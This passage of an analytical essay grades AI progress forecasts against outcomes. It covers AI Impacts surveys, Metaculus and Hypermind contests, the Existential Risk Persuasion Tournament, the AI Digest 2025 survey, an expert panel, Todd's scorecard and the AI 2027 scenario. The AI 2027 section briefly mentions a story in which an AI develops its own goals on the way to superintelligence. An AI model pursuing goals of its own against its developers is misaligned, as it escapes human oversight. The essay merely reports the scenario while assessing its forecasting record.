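The researchers had therefore judged the overall pace well, and neither a general discount for hype nor a general allowance for surprises would have improved their forecasts. They were much worse at judging which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost exactly as well as the experts.

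This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted 10% at five and a half years, although they must have meant a higher probability. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, which worsened the score to 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But this was only one shuffle, and another could have given a different score.

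With so few milestones, one disputed judgment can also change the score noticeably. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-scoring high-school history essay. Alexander counted that milestone as reached in 2023, the year the researchers had expected. If Levermore had agreed, the experts' score would have risen to about 0.24, because the rounding reduced their forecast to only a 10% chance of it happening by then.

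Alexander reviewed the same forecasts and judged them "just right." By Alexander's count, the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Only one outcome fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a slingshot video game, and it hadn't. Levermore noticed that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

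For dates that are not yet due, Levermore cautiously suggests trusting an estimate slightly less if it differs from the experts' by more than a factor of 1.5. Applied to the 2016 forecast that HLMI was 45 years away, this would cast some doubt on any date before 2046 or after 2083. But the test covered only the first few years of forecasts, and Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

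### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly new respondents from the same two conferences. Readers can use Alexander's tables to compare the two sets of median dates with what had happened by 2023.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
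| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2022 forecasts were far worse. Alexander found nine milestones that had arrived before the date the researchers gave, and none that had arrived on time or late. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. Some had already been reached when the researchers answered. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents put that achievement five years in the future.

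Perhaps the researchers assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and decided they must have misunderstood the question. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey ended, and the judges whose rulings Alexander used decided that it met five of the remaining milestones. That explanation doesn't apply to these five, because no laboratory had publicly reached them when the researchers answered. The researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. They were also poor at putting the milestones in order. The correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks that AI mastered was only 0.1 to 0.2. They had again expected AI to master Angry Birds first.

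Alexander suspects that respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard task, as people are said to do when they put AGI twenty or thirty years away. The 2016 answers look consistent with this, since 15 of the 32 median forecasts were for exactly ten years, including those for writing Python, composing a hit song, assembling any Lego set and outrunning people over five kilometers. Careful study of each task would probably not have produced the same number so often.

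Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates slipped by a median of three years. That is halfway between the six years expected if respondents were only giving the same number of years each time and the zero expected if they were tracking fixed dates and had learned nothing surprising. The success of the 2016 forecasts was therefore partly luck. People who say "five to ten years" about anything moderately difficult will look accurate in a period when such things take that long, and badly wrong when they are only months away.

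Some answers did change in response to news. Zhang and colleagues found that the expected date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey, and they suggest that advances in language processing were the reason. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051, while those surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027.

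### The Millennium Prize problems

Researchers still thought AI was decades away from solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. The 2023 survey included a question about solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving one within 27 years, or by about 2050.

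AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Its paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarizes their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." But their forecast for AI solving a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem moved later, from about 27 years away in 2023 to almost 30 years away in 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date was about 2054.

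In September 2026, the month the survey came out, OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. The median forecast was 28 years too late. The solution came 21 months after the survey was conducted instead of about 29 years, which gives a pace multiplier of about 17, compared with 0.25 for Simon's chess prediction.

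A median of 2054 doesn't rule out an early success, so the size of the surprise depends on the rest of the probability distribution. A researcher who gave even odds of a solution by 2054, and the same chance in each year until it came, would have put the chance of a solution within 21 months at about 4%. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but bad luck is a poor explanation here because, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

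Forecasters outside the survey were not much better prepared. Todd, who also answers the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. One reason was that Todd expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, such as those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and having new ideas. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast is harder to fault because it included substantial help as well as a full solution, and its period covers a success in 2026. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy."

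The "just right" verdict on the 2016 survey and the 28-year error in the 2024 survey concern different groups of respondents, but the 2016 answers alone also combine accuracy overall with errors on particular tasks. The researchers expected several games and household robots too early and much of the writing and programming too late, and these errors canceled out when graders counted all the milestones together. That balance depended on which tasks AI Impacts chose. A quarter of the milestones involved games, and if more had involved writing and programming instead, the same researchers' forecasts would probably have been judged too late overall.

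Early grading also hides errors in forecasts of distant milestones. In 2016 the researchers forecast that AI would take 50 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. AI had not done so by February 2023, so Levermore's method gave the forecast a near-perfect score of 0.01, which helped lower the average. If AI's 2026 results meet the milestone, as seems likely, the forecast was about 40 years too late and would now score 0.81.

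Forecasts that prove too late can be furthest off for the tasks that researchers consider hardest. A milestone expected in three years can arrive at most three years early, while one expected in fifty years can arrive almost fifty years early. The average error across many near milestones is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the distant forecasts may be.

The researchers' forecast for HLMI is also distant, but that doesn't mean it is about thirty years too late as well. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the last task machines master, and mathematics may be far from the last. The same researchers who expected machines to need decades to prove great theorems expected one to fold laundry as well as the best humans by early 2022.

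## Forecasting tournaments and panels on test scores, 2019 to 2026

Forecasting tournaments pay or rank people by their accuracy, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had nothing to gain from being right. Tournaments usually ask for probabilities across the possible results, so a grader can tell a near miss from an outcome forecasters thought almost impossible. Since 2019, several have included questions about AI, mostly about test scores a few months or years ahead.

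### Metaculus, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one prediction. Forecasters competed for prize money by predicting outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares the predictions with the outcomes for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Some questions were about the best scores on benchmarks, and others were about computing power, the number of new papers in various subfields, or economic figures such as the market value of technology companies.

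Prieto found the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. For example, if Metaculus gave a 90% chance that the best score on a test would be 75 or lower, a best score of exactly 75 would fall at the 90th percentile, near the fast end of what the forecasters thought possible. If forecasts are unbiased and have the right amount of confidence, about a tenth of the results will fall in each tenth of the percentile range.

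The 69 results were spread evenly enough that Prieto found no evidence of bias overall, but errors in opposite directions had canceled out, as in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Benchmark scores rose faster than Metaculus predicted, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. The economic figures were also slightly lower than predicted, though chance could explain that.

Prieto doubts that the tournament's measures other than benchmark scores reveal much about AI, though the results could also mean, as Prieto mentions, that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Some of the top machines don't have graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. The number of papers that appear in six months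 may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. The underestimate of benchmark scores is therefore the tournament result most relevant to the distance to AGI.

The tournament's predictions were only slightly better than chance. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for putting high probability on the value that occurred. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range earns zero. The tournament's predictions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities, and about 30% scored below zero. AI questions may be harder, or these may have attracted less careful work despite the prizes. Accuracy was no worse on questions due in about two years than on those due within one, but that range is too short to show how accurate forecasts for 2040 will be.

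The forecasters were also overconfident when their predictions were too high. In a well-calibrated set of predictions, results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. When Metaculus predicted too high a value, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. Prieto adds that most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament mainly covers a period of slower progress than the one since.

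### The 2021 contest on mathematics and general knowledge

The largest known errors of that period come from a different contest. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on two tests one year ahead. One was MATH, a set of problems from American high-school mathematics contests. Most college graduates would get well under half of them right. The other was MMLU, which covers general knowledge.

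Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score reached 50%. They expected MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, and it rose to 68%. The pace multiplier was about 1.8 for MMLU and about 7 for MATH, if the MATH forecast started from the 7% that the best model scored when the test came out.

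The forecasters had some reason for caution about MATH. Its creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters did. A year later Steinhardt made new predictions for July 2023, which were more accurate. The results fell at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle of the predicted range.

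### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, after the MATH result was public. It had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

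Accounts differ on the exact split between superforecasters and experts, though the two groups were about the same size in each. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In a 2024 interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris), the institute's research director recalled about 100 superforecasters and between 80 and 100 experts, which better fits a split of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

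Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and once more after seeing what other teams had concluded. They explained their reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered questions about catastrophe and human extinction, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

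Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, they also gave participants bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what the others would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement, but few people changed their minds.

The sample has some weaknesses. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. There were also few AI specialists, and only nine of them answered a question about when advanced AI would arrive, so an "expert" figure on AI may reflect a handful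 of people.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. Four of those were about what AI systems could do. They covered MATH and MMLU again, along with QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

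| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more. For the three test scores, the figures are presumably the chance of a score at least that high. If so, no single expert figure is very surprising, since even perfectly calibrated forecasters would see a quarter of results land in the top quarter of their range. It is more notable that all four results landed in the top half. This would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the questions were independent, but they were not. The same few AI models set the records on most of these tests, so one unexpectedly good generation of models could have produced all four errors.

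### The Olympiad gold medal

The Olympiad question is the clearest of the four. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. The problems are new every year, so they can't have been in an AI system's training data.

Just before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet achieved a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think then scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In 2022 the median superforecaster had expected an AI gold medal in 2035 and the median AI expert in 2030, about ten and five years too late.

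A superforecaster who gave the result, a gold medal by July 2025, a 2.3% chance receives a Brier penalty of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, where the worst possible penalty is 1. An expert who gave it 8.6% receives 0.835. The penalties are close even though the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely, because the Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Those differences would matter a great deal to someone betting on the result. A $1 bet would have returned about $43 at odds the superforecasters considered fair, but only about $12 at the experts' odds.

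One such miss doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. It is stronger evidence when combined with the other three results and with the 2021 forecasts, which had missed on two of the same tests a year earlier. The participants had also stopped updating at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the summer of 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of a gold medal, anyone following the subject would have given a much higher probability.

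### People against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, counting only experts' answers to questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the third percentile of participants.

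Individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but it was not enough to beat the trend rule.

This result is easy to misapply to AI because the 38 questions also covered weapons, energy and climate, and many asked about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark. Extending a trend is more promising for AI because benchmark scores had been rising, but the forecaster has to decide which trend to extend and over what period.

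The same participants expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. So general scepticism about new technology does not explain why the participants underestimated AI. Adjusting their climate forecasts towards faster progress, to correct for their AI errors, would have made those forecasts worse.

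Both groups also seem to have been cautious about how much companies would spend on AI. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. When those forecasts were fairly new, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the blog found in the full tournament report that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, which would have made their forecasts less accurate if the blog's prediction was right.

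### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

The organizers hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose views about the distant future deserve more weight. The AI experts had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters had given 0.38%. If the more accurate participants had mostly taken one side, that would have been a reason to prefer that side.

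The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't dismiss the experts' fears by pointing to the superforecasters' record, or defend them by pointing to the experts' better forecasts of AI test scores.

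The test was not powerful enough to rule out a connection. With only 38 questions, most of them about subjects other than AI, luck accounts for much of anyone's score. The long-range questions were also about catastrophe, which depends on how people respond to AI as well as on how soon it arrives, so someone who is good at predicting when AGI will arrive may still be bad at predicting what follows.

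In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published study of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason for the missing correlation. They found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They argue that this pattern fits people who look for evidence to support what they already believe, and who do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that two people can expect the same test scores in 2025 and have honest reasons to disagree about what happens fifty years later.

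A later project by the institute supports the simpler explanation. It brought together 22 people, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Half were alarmed and put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25%, while the rest were sceptics who put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the researchers looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and should bring the two groups' estimates closer. They expected the best question they found to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

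The two groups, each about half of the 22, hardly disagreed about whether very capable AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas, and the alarmed group gave 88%. Accurate forecasts of test scores up to 2030 would therefore leave most of their dispute unresolved.

The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of machine superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

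### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey of forecasts for the coming year. Its 421 participants came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and their main incentive was a place on a leaderboard. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. They expected AGI much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

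If AI enthusiasts tend to hype AI, we would expect this group's forecasts to have been too high. The table gives the median forecasts and the results, which Epoch AI analyzed with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The pace multipliers are calculated from those figures. OpenAI's o3 model set new records on three of the tests in December 2024, and the starting points for those tests include its records.

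| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
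| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The forecasts for the five tests were about right overall, with a median multiplier of 1.1. The only one that was too high was for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Many forecasters expected that score to approach the test's practical ceiling because companies were working hard to raise it. Epoch AI could not explain why the score stopped near 81%, even though different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

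Some of this accuracy came from luck. People who answered the FrontierMath question before o3 came out gave a median about 30% below the final score, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it, so the combined forecast landed almost exactly on the result. The starting and final scores also came from different evaluators. OpenAI measured o3's starting score at about 24%, while Epoch AI, which ran the year-end evaluation, measured the same model at closer to 18.7%. Starting from 18.7%, the multiplier would be 1.0 only if the forecasters had expected a gain of 22 points, but they expected 16 from the 24% they had seen.

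The best score on Cybench was 20 points above the median forecast, even though the trend was visible in the scores already available. Some who explained their forecasts based them on how hard the problems looked and did not extrapolate from those scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers invites scrutiny.

Participants could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of the ranges did, so they were slightly too wide. The figure was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts have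 an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons forecast accounts for most of that score. Many participants doubted that AI would invent a truly new threat, and did not expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

Participants underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, but their forecast would still have been too low with an up-to-date one. OpenAI and Anthropic together had yearly revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. The group overestimated the rise in public concern, which was only about a tenth of what they expected, so enthusiasm for AI did not lead to the same kind of error on every subject.

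### Short and long timelines, the same accuracy

The survey tested more directly than the 2022 tournament whether good short-range forecasts support a near date for AGI. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 gave more aggressive forecasts on the tests, but the two groups scored almost the same, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Those with later dates averaged 0.059 and those with earlier dates averaged −0.014, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2.

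Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland expected it around 2031 when the forecasts began. They could agree that AI will master the available tests quickly and still disagree about how much those tests measure. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A high score on RE-Bench therefore does not mean that AI can take over the research.

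The equal scores therefore don't settle the disagreement between the two camps. Supporters of a near date did not exaggerate 2025 progress on tests, so their view can't be rejected on that ground. But anyone who infers a near date from the tests still has to show that the remaining work resembles them.

### The expert panel's near-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025. Every month it asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and a sample of the public for new predictions. Sarma and colleagues write that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify who responds best to new evidence. Zhang and colleagues had matched only 49 people, while the panel could compare forecasts from 264 experts and superforecasters over nine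 months.

Those people had raised their expectations of AI slightly. They rated its likely effect on society by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose by 0.20 among experts, to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, to 7.89.

The panel's spring 2026 forecast of the time horizon at 80% reliability soon proved too cautious. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest known horizon was an hour and a half. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours, and the public's was 3. METR reported a measurement of just over three hours on May 8, so most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had arrived in less than three weeks.

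The experts' figure of 3.4 hours may have come from extending the trend from 2019 to 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every seven months on average over that period, and at that pace an hour and a half in April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts may have reached the figure another way, but it makes no allowance for the faster growth that had appeared toward the end of the period.

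The experts' longer forecast implied even slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Even at one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in about September 2027, so the experts were predicting a marked slowdown after 2026. They may have expected a constraint such as a shortage of computing power, or they may have picked a round year that sounded reasonable, as respondents to the AI Impacts surveys seem to have done.

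The superforecasters predicted faster progress than the others here, which reverses the order of 2022. A group that was too cautious in one period may not stay more cautious than the others in the next.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, graded its forecasts and others in October 2026. He had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had said the article repeated company hype. But most of the errors he found in the forecasts were underestimates of AI progress.

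| Measure | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | End of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% | End of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | End of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in the spring |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% | End of 2025 | 5.7% |
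| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected higher scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro than most of the panel did, and AI still passed both forecasts a year early. Todd had also predicted 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, a level AI had nearly reached by September 2026. The AI Digest group's forecast for FrontierMath was much more accurate. At the start of 2025, its median forecast was 40% by the end of that year, higher than the figure Todd chose in August for a year later. Better information is unlikely to explain the difference, since Todd had seen several more months of results.

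Todd counted five formal forecasts. For three, the outcome was within the stated range or on course to be. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd also correctly predicted, as most forecasters did, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd may have overestimated only revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Actual revenue still exceeded nearly everyone else's forecasts, including the one in *AI 2027*.

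The timing of the scorecard biases it toward finding that forecasts were too slow. A prediction for the end of 2026 can be proven too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be proven too high until the year is over. Grading in October will therefore catch most of the underestimates and few of the overestimates. Counting hits and misses before the deadline exaggerates how often forecasts were too low, though this doesn't explain away the result on FrontierMath, where AI had reached almost three times the predicted score with three months left.

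The measures in the table are also related, because better models raise scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen time horizons and attract paying customers. Eighteen months of unexpectedly fast progress could account for most of the rows, so the five underestimates are not five independent pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious.

### Two errors in reading a trend

Todd traced the slow forecasts to two errors. One was averaging an old trend with a new one. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

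Suppose that AI has a time horizon of one hour, which will double either every seven months, as before, or every four months. After 28 months it will be 16 hours on the old trend and 128 hours on the new one. A forecaster who averages the two doubling times, to get five and a half months, will predict about 34 hours. That is about twice the right answer if the old trend returns, and about a quarter of it if the new one lasts.

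Choosing a middle figure was defensible in early 2025, when either trend might have held, and one outcome can't prove that Todd should have given the new trend more weight. But a single number near the middle doesn't show that the evidence pointed to two quite different futures. The forecaster in the example would do better to split most of the probability evenly between values near 16 hours and values near 128, and leave the rest for a further speedup, a possibility Todd also underrated.

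Todd's other error was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On a test where the score has been doubling at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who counts the first rise as two points will expect the score to go from 10% to only 12%. Early scores on a hard test are nearly always small, so this habit makes forecasters expect slow progress just before the score climbs fastest.

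A score can't keep doubling, since it can't exceed 100%. One way to allow for this is to double the odds of a correct answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A system that scores 10% gets one answer right for every nine it gets wrong. If the odds double at each step, the score goes from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%, and the steps then shrink as the score nears 100%. At a score of 80%, doubling the odds adds only nine points.

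The same rule is a reason not to expect too large a gain on a test that AI has nearly mastered. SWE-Bench Verified started at 71.7%, and the AI Digest forecast of 88% required the odds of a correct answer to almost triple within a year, but they rose by about two thirds. On FrontierMath, where Todd's forecast had been too low, the odds went from about two right answers for every three wrong at the end of 2025 to more than fifteen for every one wrong by the following September.

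## The AI 2027 scenario, graded against events

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, describes the whole path to AGI. Someone could forecast every test score correctly and still not know how those scores would lead to AGI. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. His coauthors included Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had worked on AI safety and policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

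The group described events up to the middle of 2025, worked out what would probably follow, and kept extending the story this way until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped everything and started again. The published story follows an invented American company called OpenBrain, covering 2025 and 2026 in periods of a few months and 2027 month by month. In 2025 AI agents can order a burrito but often get it wrong, while specialized agents begin to change programming. In early 2027 AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding. AI then speeds up AI research, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scenario's central claim is that automated coding leads to superintelligence this quickly.

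*AI 2027* follows a timetable that its authors did not think more likely than not. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In the scenario, rapid progress begins with the "superhuman coder," an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. According to Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Lifland's median for it was 2030. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped write the scenario's timelines supplement, said 2033. One of the scenario's authors, commenting on the essay *My AI predictions for 2027*, called the timetable roughly an 80th-percentile forecast, meaning there was about one chance in five that AI would advance so fast.

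Many of the story's details were even less likely. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the group tried to choose the most probable course on the big questions and then had to fill in specifics. The group gave the specific goals the AI develops in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, and the speed of progress is a better test.

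### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

*AI 2027* attracted attention partly because Kokotajlo had published a similar year-by-year story of AI's progress, "What 2026 Looks Like," in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The earlier story correctly predicted models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power while a model answers, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Kokotajlo and coauthors agree that it got many things wrong.

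That is a good record for a story written in 2021, but both verdicts come from people who worked on the sequel. Selection also flatters the record, because few people go back to the 2021 scenarios that proved inaccurate. The essay is a reason to take Kokotajlo's next forecast seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecast will be as accurate.

### The first grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated pace multipliers for the scenario's predictions about 2025, including one for the valuation of AI companies. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted speed.

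The group's overall figure was about 65%, averaged by category so that the many predictions about computing power would not dominate. For example, if seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace and one about research was at 0.2, counting each equally would give 0.9, but averaging the two categories would give 0.6. The group preferred to average by category because it was more uncertain about how capable computing power would make AI than about how much of it companies would have, and because it could measure capabilities directly.

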